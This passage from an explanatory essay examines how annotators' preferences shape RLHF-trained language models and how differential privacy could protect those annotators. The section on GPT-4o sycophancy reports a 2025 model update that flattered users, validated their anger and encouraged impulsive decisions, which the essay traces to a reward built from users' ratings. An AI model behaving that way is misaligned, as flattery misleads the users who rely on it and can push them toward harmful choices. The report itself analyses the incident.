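For comparison, training on all annotators' ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by about 8 points, and training on all annotators' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24. The political difference was therefore more than half as large as the gain in emotional awareness, and the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh as large as the reduction in toxicity.

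The groups that rated the original answers as more emotionally aware produced models that showed less emotional awareness. Leniency might explain this. If conservatives more readily called an answer emotionally aware, their ratings would have labelled more answers with little emotional awareness as good ones. The models would then have learned how strictly each group used the scale, even if both groups liked the same kind of answer. This difference cancels out when people compare two answers directly, as in ordinary RLHF.

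The women's and men's models trained on toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and those trained on emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity. A small difference is still possible. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, a little over a quarter of its effect on toxicity. If the difference in toxicity between the women's and men's models carried over in the same proportion, they would differ in emotional awareness by about 1 point, which would be easy to miss.

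Members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. A model trained on women's ratings therefore reflects average ratings that differ from those of many individual women.

The samples were also small. The study had 138 Black participants, so the contrast involving them used at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group. Repeating the training on seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model, but another 138 people might have produced a different gap. A useful control would be to train models on ratings from two random groups of the same size and measure how much the models differ.

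#### Keeping or removing disagreement

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they trained on every rating, 15.8 when they used the majority's rating of each answer, and 3.9 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. Majority voting leaves about a third as many labels as using every rating, but the smaller dataset can't fully explain the weaker result, because averaging the ratings leaves equally few labels and lowered toxicity by 22.9 points. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects dissenters' ratings.

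#### DPO and GRPO

Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, which learns from scores for the model's own answers. They trained models on both qualities at once. DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and raised emotional awareness by 8.4, while GRPO lowered toxicity by only 2.0 and raised emotional awareness by only 2.9.

This comparison pooled everyone's ratings, so it doesn't show whether group differences remain after GRPO. If they shrank as much as the overall effect on emotional awareness did, the political difference of 5.0 points would fall to about 1.7.

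### Values from pretraining

A released model may sound liberal even if its annotators weren't, because reward models usually start as language models and may keep some of the values they learned from their original training text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used the models to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, one developer's reward models had received the same preference data, but on this question the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

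To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers used a list of words that psychologists associate with either agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. These differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

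The original language models had the same leanings. To find the words that most distinguish two language models, Christian and colleagues calculated

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is about 0.48. Without the first part of the formula, nonsense words would dominate the results. A word with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a much larger log-ratio, but its score is almost zero because neither model would ever say it. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

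The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and those built on Llama or Gemma.

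Tens of thousands of these general-purpose comparisons left a reward model's broad values partly intact, so the retired nurse is unlikely to change such values with her 800 rankings. Fewer comparisons might be enough if they directly concerned the value in question. Her dislike of sympathetic openings may be more likely to affect the reward model, because she can express it whenever two answers open differently.

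Pretraining doesn't explain the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because the two models in each pair started out identical. Inferring annotators' values from a single finished model is much harder, because the model's values may come from pretraining instead. Christian and colleagues measured reward models' scores and did not train policies on them. In full RLHF, the policy also has its own pretrained values, which may differ from the reward model's.

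### Values from example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the views expressed in language models' answers changed during training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that PRISM's annotators wrote. They used GPT-4o to classify each model's answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning strongly shifted these views toward the attitudes in the training examples. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers about immigration became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The change was nearly complete within the first tenth of training. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its answers became 15 points more supportive. In samples of texts on these topics,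 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's answers. If OpenAI's annotators helped make GPT-3.5 cautious, their influence could have reached the new model through those answers, even though none of them worked on it.

The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, using DPO, a variant called SimPO, and PPO with a separate reward model. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drifts", which seems too strong. PPO with UltraFeedback's AI judgments made answers 5 points more supportive on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. The shift on climate change is larger than the one Alpaca caused on immigration.

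Their explanation for the generally smaller changes is persuasive, though. The two answers in a comparison usually take similar positions and differ in things like length and tone. If both answers take the same view of immigration, an annotator's choice between them can pass on how she likes answers to open, but not her own view of immigration.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated answers on opposite sides for 9,453 prompts and labelled the same side as preferred throughout. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO made the Llama model's answers on immigration 53 points more supportive. When the preferred answers were opposed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO had little effect, raising support by 0 points in the first case and lowering it by 2 in the second.

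This is unusually direct evidence on whether values pass through a reward model to a policy. At the researchers' settings, PPO did not pass on a preference that nearly every comparison shared, so one annotator's political views would have been unlikely to reach the policy. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, and found larger shifts when they weakened it. But PPO had moved support for immigration by 11 points with ordinary comparisons, which suggests that a model's views can also change as a side effect of rewards for something else, such as giving a definite answer.

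### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much clearer effect of a reward on a habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures usually appeared in metaphors, and they became even more common with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's staff noticed that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

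The company then compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

The habit also spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied. During training, creature words became more common in answers given under the Nerdy instruction, and increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit in later models. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres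 and pigeons.

OpenAI identified a reward signal as the source but doesn't say whether people or an AI judge shaped that signal, so the episode isn't evidence that any annotator liked goblins. It shows how a policy can turn a slight tendency in its rewards into a visible habit, and how that habit can continue after the reward is gone.

Suppose the nurse's judgments led the reward model to score sympathetic openings lower, but only on questions about dressing wounds. The policy might still become blunter on other subjects. Removing her data from the next reward model might not reverse this if developers had already reused the policy's answers as training examples.

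### Where did "delve" come from?

ChatGPT is known for overusing the word "delve". In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the habit came from African workers who had written examples in their own English, because "delve" was more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. If so, the word would have reached ChatGPT through demonstrations rather than through a reward model.

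#### Annotators' English

There is little evidence that "delve" is especially Nigerian. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in scientific abstracts. They searched texts from different varieties of English and found no variety in which these words were particularly frequent. But most varieties had only about a million words of text, and "delve" appears roughly once per million words on Wikipedia, so a sample of that size might contain one or two examples, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

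Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English in a collection of online news, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was among the top countries. This doesn't directly refute Hern, because news is different from business writing. The figures may also include articles written with ChatGPT, since use of the phrase across the collection nearly tripled in 2023. Even so, the figures count against treating "delve" as a distinctively African contribution.

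#### Annotators' preferences

People could also introduce a word by preferring answers that contain it, even if they rarely use it themselves. In a 2024 study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. They found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

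Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger experiment with 400 people from countries where AI companies might hire annotators, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. The participants chose between pairs of abstracts of similar length, one of which contained more of the words that Llama's chat version uses unusually often. They preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

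If that preference is real, it could matter. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, and at a beta of 0.05 that gap would make the ideal policy about seven times as likely to choose the wordier style, relative to the alternative.

But the evidence is weaker than the main test's p < 0.01 suggests, because that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant could give up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but its reported test compares the 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The published figures give a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

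The experiment also can't explain "delve", because the researchers removed abstracts that contained it or any of the other 20 most notorious words. It had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that a preference came from the participants' English. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried annotators might treat certain words as a sign of quality. They also consider age, since annotators tend to be young and most of these words were already becoming more popular.

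#### What training adds

Something in later training seems to make models use these words more often. Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts to Llama 3.2's base version, which had learned only to predict text, and to its chat version. The base version used "underscore" as a verb 4.3 times per million words, and the chat version used it 124.9 times. Of 32 words that researchers had identified as overused by language models, 28 were more common in the chat version.

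Juzek and Ward attribute this mainly to human preferences, but the two versions also differ in supervised fine-tuning, which they say isn't known to cause overuse of words. The later goblin episode gives some reason to doubt that, because OpenAI found the creature words in its fine-tuning data. Llama 3 learned from preferences through DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that the words passed through one.

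A single English dialect also seems too narrow an explanation. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared the words GPT-4.1-mini used to complete sentences from news articles with those in the original endings. The model overused verbs meaning "emphasise", "stress" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns such as "importance" in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 continuations and in 16 of the human ones.

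English-speaking annotators may still be partly responsible. A model that learns from English comparisons to emphasise things might do the same in other languages, just as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. But such a broad habit is almost no evidence of where the annotators came from.

The evidence that ChatGPT's use of "delve" came from African annotators is weak, but the claim has had consequences for people. After the investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians and others objected that they had learned such words at school. Ugwuanyi argues that blaming African annotators for the word encourages people to treat African English as suspect.

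### Sycophancy and users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

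The effect can be large even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the main reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.3, while users' ratings raise it by 0.2. If the two rewards have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined effect is

0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.20

and training discourages flattery. If the weights change to 0.3 and 0.7, the effect becomes

0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.05

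and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a finished model's habits may reveal more about how developers combined the rewards than about what any group of raters wanted.

Users also influenced the decision to release the model. In a trial, the small number who used it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. Users' taste for agreeable answers may therefore have affected both the training and the release.

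This is good evidence that ratings from a large population can contribute to a habit in a released model, but it doesn't prove that they caused it alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up data. The ratings came from ChatGPT's users, who hadn't been hired or instructed as annotators.

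### Leaving out one annotator

No published experiment seems to have left out one annotator's judgments, retrained both the reward model and the policy, and compared the resulting policies. Ouyang and colleagues left out groups of InstructGPT's contractors but compared only reward models. Ali and colleagues compared trained language models, but they studied whole groups of annotators and didn't use a separate reward model. Bhatia and colleagues trained both a reward model and a policy, but their strongest test used artificial preferences.

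Early developers may have had little reason to look for individual effects, because they wanted annotators to apply the designers' standards. Coyne quotes an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, which aimed to produce the best possible summaries "according to our judgments".

The effect would also be hard to detect. Replacing all the liberals' ratings with conservatives' ratings changed emotional awareness by 5 points. If the effect is proportional, replacing one person's ratings in a team of forty would change it by about 0.125 points. For a behaviour that appears in half of a policy's answers, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2.5 million answers from each policy and many repeated training runs.

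In a cheaper experiment, researchers could create an artificially strong preference by altering one annotator's choices to always reject sympathetic openings. They would train a policy with that annotator supplying 20% of the comparisons, then repeat the training with 10%, 5% and 2.5%, each time comparing the policy with one trained on the annotator's original choices. This would show how large one person's share has to be for a preference to affect the policy after both reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

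## Can a privacy guarantee on the reward model protect annotators?

A privacy guarantee on the reward model also covers the policy if the annotators' data doesn't reach the policy in any other way. But most available methods protect one choice or one comparison at a time, which does little for an annotator who contributed hundreds. Protecting everything a person contributed requires adding far more noise, and in one experiment a moderate guarantee of this kind left the policy worse than it was before it learned from preferences.

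### Differential privacy

The standard guarantee is differential privacy. In the words of the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy*, an algorithm's behaviour "hardly changes when a single individual joins or leaves the dataset". Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one entry, and any set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome with the first dataset) ≤ e^epsilon × P(outcome with the second) + delta

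The probabilities come from random noise that developers add during training. A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Delta allows for a small chance that the limit fails, typically about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the entry is the retired nurse's whole contribution, and that training without it has a 20% chance of producing a policy that opens with sympathy less than one time in ten. Ignoring delta, the chance with the entry included is at most 22% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 54% at an epsilon of 1. Differential privacy limits an annotator's effect on every property of the policy in this way, however unusual the annotator, whereas the leave-one-out test measures one annotator's effect on one property.

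Epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. Jiang and colleagues prove that when an annotator's secret is a choice between two answers, seeing the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds of guessing it by at most e^epsilon. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure at an epsilon of 1, 95% at 3, and 99.97% at 8. An epsilon of 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection, though a real attack may learn much less than these limits allow.

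### Why the policy inherits the guarantee

Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is equally private. For any set of policies, training produces a policy in that set exactly when it starts from a reward model in some corresponding set. The guarantee already limits how much one entry can change the probability of getting a reward model in that corresponding set, so the same limit applies to the policies. If training also makes random choices, the limit holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore for the average over them.

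The rule is the privacy counterpart of the data processing inequality. Once the reward model has a privacy guarantee, developers can run PPO or GRPO for as long as they like, train ten different policies and publish them all without weakening the annotators' protection.

The rule fails if the protected data gets in by another route, such as demonstrations the nurse wrote or her vote on which model to release. Testing training runs on her comparisons to choose the best one also uses her data again. Developers can add noise to those routes too, but the epsilons add up, so a reward model with an epsilon of 1 and demonstrations with an epsilon of 2 give a total of 3.

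Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, consider a developer who already has a reward model with no privacy guarantee and uses it to pick the best of several answers. An attacker could send carefully chosen prompts and watch which answers come back. Their remedy is to add random noise to each score before picking, which gives

epsilon = 2 × (largest effect of one person's data on any score) / noise scale

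If one person can change a score by at most 0.1 and the noise scale is 0.25, epsilon is 0.8. With very many candidate answers, this procedure gives the same results as the ideal RLHF policy with beta equal to the noise scale, so a strong KL penalty provides some privacy by itself. But the 0.8 covers only one answer. Over a hundred answers, the epsilons add up to 80, whereas a private reward model's epsilon stays the same however many answers it scores. The developer also has to know the most one person can change a score, and ordinary reward models have no proven limit on this.

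### One choice, one comparison or one person

A privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one entry in the dataset. The weakest version protects only the label (which answer the annotator chose) and treats the text as public. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) uses this version to protect labelers. Another version protects the whole comparison, including the prompt and both answers. This matters when users write the prompts, because a question that mentions someone's illness, age, job and home region may identify that person. The strongest version protects everything one person contributed.

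The simplest way to protect a label is randomised response, which flips some labels at random before training:

P(flip) = 1 / (1 + e^epsilon)

At an epsilon of 1, this is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Anyone who sees a label saying that the nurse chose the plain answer can't be sure that she did. The developer knows the flip rate, though, and can correct for it on average. If the true split between two answers is 73 to 27, the flipped labels will split about 61 to 39, and

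(0.61 − 0.27) / (1 − 2 × 0.27)

gives back roughly 0.73. The correction magnifies chance variation, so for close choices the developer needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons for the same precision. Stricter settings cost much more. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that the best achievable shortfall in the policy's performance is proportional to 1/((e^epsilon − 1)² × number of comparisons), apart from logarithmic factors. By that formula, moving from an epsilon of 1 to 0.1 takes about 270 times as many comparisons.

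Because the flipping happens before training, it protects the labels under DPO as well as RLHF. Jiang and colleagues designed a more efficient method for DPO. They show that reversing a choice changes the training update only along one line in the space of the model's parameters, so they add noise only along that line. They tested the method on models with up to 32 billion parameters and found no notable loss of quality. Their guarantee assumes that training uses each comparison once, and a second pass would double epsilon.

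None of this protects a person who supplies many labels. If the nurse gives 100 labels, each with an epsilon of 1, her worst-case total is 100, and e^100 has 44 digits. The flips also hide her taste poorly. She picks plain openings 88% of the time, and after the flips her labels still favour them 68% of the time. Someone who knew which 100 labels were hers could tell with near certainty which way she leaned, even while unsure about each choice. An attacker who sees only the policy has a much harder task, but not because of the label guarantee.

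Bringing her total epsilon down to 1 would require an epsilon of 0.01 for each label. The flip rate would then be 49.75%, and the developer would need about 40,000 times as many comparisons as without privacy. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the US standards agency's guide to differential privacy recommends protecting the whole person by default, because protecting single events can fail people who have many, such as those who often buy lattes.

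### A private reward model on Anthropic's comparisons

Wu, Inan and colleagues introduced the first framework for private alignment by reinforcement learning in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework adds noise in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only to reward modelling and rely on post-processing for the rest. Cho and Sun's guarantee covers one whole comparison.

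Cho and Sun use DP-SGD, a noisy form of ordinary training. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each comparison would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes and adds random noise. Frequent shrinking distorts training. Cho and Sun avoid most of it by freezing a language model and training only a final layer that turns its internal representation into a score, which limits the effect of any one comparison. By contrast, when a policy learns directly from comparisons, a very improbable answer can produce an enormous change.

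They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most roughly

d / (beta × n) + d / (beta × n² × epsilon²)

where d is the number of parameters in the final layer and n is the number of comparisons. The first term is the ordinary cost of limited data, and the second is the added cost of privacy. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 / (n × epsilon²). With 32,000 comparisons and an epsilon of 0.5, that is 1/8,000, so privacy should cost almost nothing, although the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

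Cho and Sun also prove that once n is larger than about d/epsilon, no private method can do better than the larger of d/n and d/(n² × epsilon²), again leaving out constants. Their method is therefore close to optimal in that range, under their assumption that a single reward function explains everyone's choices.

For the practical test, they trained on 32,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, using Gemma 2B, and then checked how often each method ranked the preferred answer higher in 8,000 new pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

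| Method | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The first row of the table reports the reward model's scores, while the other two report the probabilities that trained policies gave to the answers. Longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so a policy could have learned what people like and still do badly on this measure. The table therefore doesn't show that the first method produces better policies. To illustrate how the reward model could be used, Cho and Sun had it pick among Gemma's answers. The privacy guarantee covers these picks too, because they are post-processing. They did not train a policy on the private scores in this experiment.

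Accuracy barely improved as epsilon rose, which fits the prediction that privacy reduces accuracy only slightly with this much data. Cho and Sun suggest that the frozen language model was the main limit on accuracy. The results don't include the same reward model trained without noise, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost to privacy in total.

Cho and Sun compared the policies directly in simulations, where the true reward was known. With a strong KL penalty, 1,000 comparisons and an epsilon of 1, their policy's shortfall was 43% of the reference policy's. The shortfall was 106% with noise in both stages and 480% with private DPO, so both were worse than the reference policy. With a weak penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO did better than their method.

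All these guarantees cover single comparisons, so at an epsilon of 0.5 the nurse's worst-case total for 800 comparisons is 400.

### The cost of protecting a whole person

Protecting an individual annotator is hard on a small team because each member makes a large share of the judgments. Suppose a developer uses only one number, the share of choices that went to plain openings. If forty people judge the same number of pairs, one of them can move that share by at most 1/40. The standard method adds noise proportional to that maximum divided by epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, the noise typically moves the reward gap by about 0.14, nearly four times the nurse's own effect of 0.038. At a beta of 0.05, that shift changes the ideal policy's odds by a factor of about 17. With 4,000 annotators, the noise would typically change the odds by only 3%.

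Natural variation in people's choices can't replace this noise, because the guarantee has to hold even if an attacker knows everyone else's choices. A real reward model also needs noise on every parameter it learns, not just on a single number.

Zhang and colleagues show that, under user-level privacy, randomised response gets worse as each person contributes more labels. If everyone supplies four times as many, the error in the reward model roughly doubles, because each label needs much more noise. Their alternative averages the training changes from each person's comparisons, then averages the results across people and adds noise. Each person's average becomes steadier with more comparisons, so the method can add less noise.

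They tested it on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people contributing 50 comparisons each. GPT-4 judged the trained policy's summaries against those of the model before preference training. With Gemma 2B, the trained policy won 63% of the time at an epsilon of 8, but only 39% at an epsilon of 3. Policies trained with the other person-level methods also won less than half the time at an epsilon of 3. The policy therefore improved only at a setting where the formal guarantee is very weak.

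A team of forty would have a harder time. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound says that the error due to privacy is at least proportional to

1 / (number of people × √(comparisons per person) × epsilon)

This is about 11 times as large for forty people who make 800 comparisons each as for the 1,800 people in the experiment. Developers would protect individuals better by collecting a few comparisons from each of many people, which Barreto and colleagues also recommend for predicting new users' preferences.

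### What a group reveals

Even perfect protection for every individual would leave group preferences visible. If most nurses dislike sympathetic openings and the policy has learned this, someone who knows that our annotator is a nurse can guess that she dislikes them too. The guess would be just as good if she had never joined the team, so differential privacy doesn't count it as a leak.

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained a language model without privacy protection on different regions' average answers to the World Values Survey. An attacker with access to the model had a high chance of telling which region a given record came from.

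One of the protections they tested, the exponential mechanism, picks a group's answer to each survey question at random, with probability proportional to

e^(epsilon × number of people who gave the answer / 2)

At a given epsilon, the mechanism reports the majority view of a large group more reliably than that of a small group with the same split. Suppose 600 people in a region answer yes and 400 answer no. At an epsilon of 1, the mechanism favours yes by a factor of e^100, so it will practically always report the majority's view. Each person's answer is still protected, because one person changes the counts by only one. In a group of ten that splits 6 to 4, the factor is only e, and the mechanism reports the minority's view 27% of the time.

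### Privacy and minorities

Methods for preserving minority preferences often start by separating people. Personalised reward models do this for each user, and Halpern and colleagues describe proposals to train a reward model for each segment of the population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that combines several groups' reward models to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. These approaches all give a member of a small group more influence than she would have in one large pool. In a group of four, the nurse supplies a quarter of the judgments instead of a fortieth, so hiding her influence takes ten times as much noise.

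Gao and Yang (2026) encountered this problem in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. They sort comparisons into clusters that seem to reflect similar preferences, train a private reward model for each cluster, and use these models to label new answers to public prompts. Using several clusters worked better than using one, so privacy doesn't rule out preserving some variety. But the smallest cluster determines the privacy loss, and the method discards clusters with too few comparisons, so the rarest preferences are the first to be lost.

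Zhang and colleagues' method can remove minorities more directly. At each step, training continues only if about four fifths or more of all pairs of people would change the reward model in similar ways. The method then drops anyone who resembles fewer than half of the others. If 10% of people agree with one another but differ sharply from the rest, about 82% of pairs are similar (0.9² + 0.1²), so training continues and the method drops the whole 10%. If the minority is 20%, only 68% of pairs are similar and training stops.

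The nurse would probably pass this check because she differs from her colleagues only about openings, but people who disagree with the majority about most things would not. The method's theory assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same reward function, in which case outliers carry no useful information. That assumption fails when a minority really wants something different.

Cho and Sun's lower bound suggests that part of this conflict is unavoidable. The proof compares two worlds in which people want the same thing except on one rare kind of prompt. A private method can't react strongly to the few comparisons that would distinguish the worlds, so it needs more comparisons. If the nurse is the only annotator who asks about dressing wounds, a reward model that protects her whole contribution can learn very little from her judgments about how to answer those questions. Cho and Sun leave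 open how to combine several groups' reward models privately without making the resulting policy worse.
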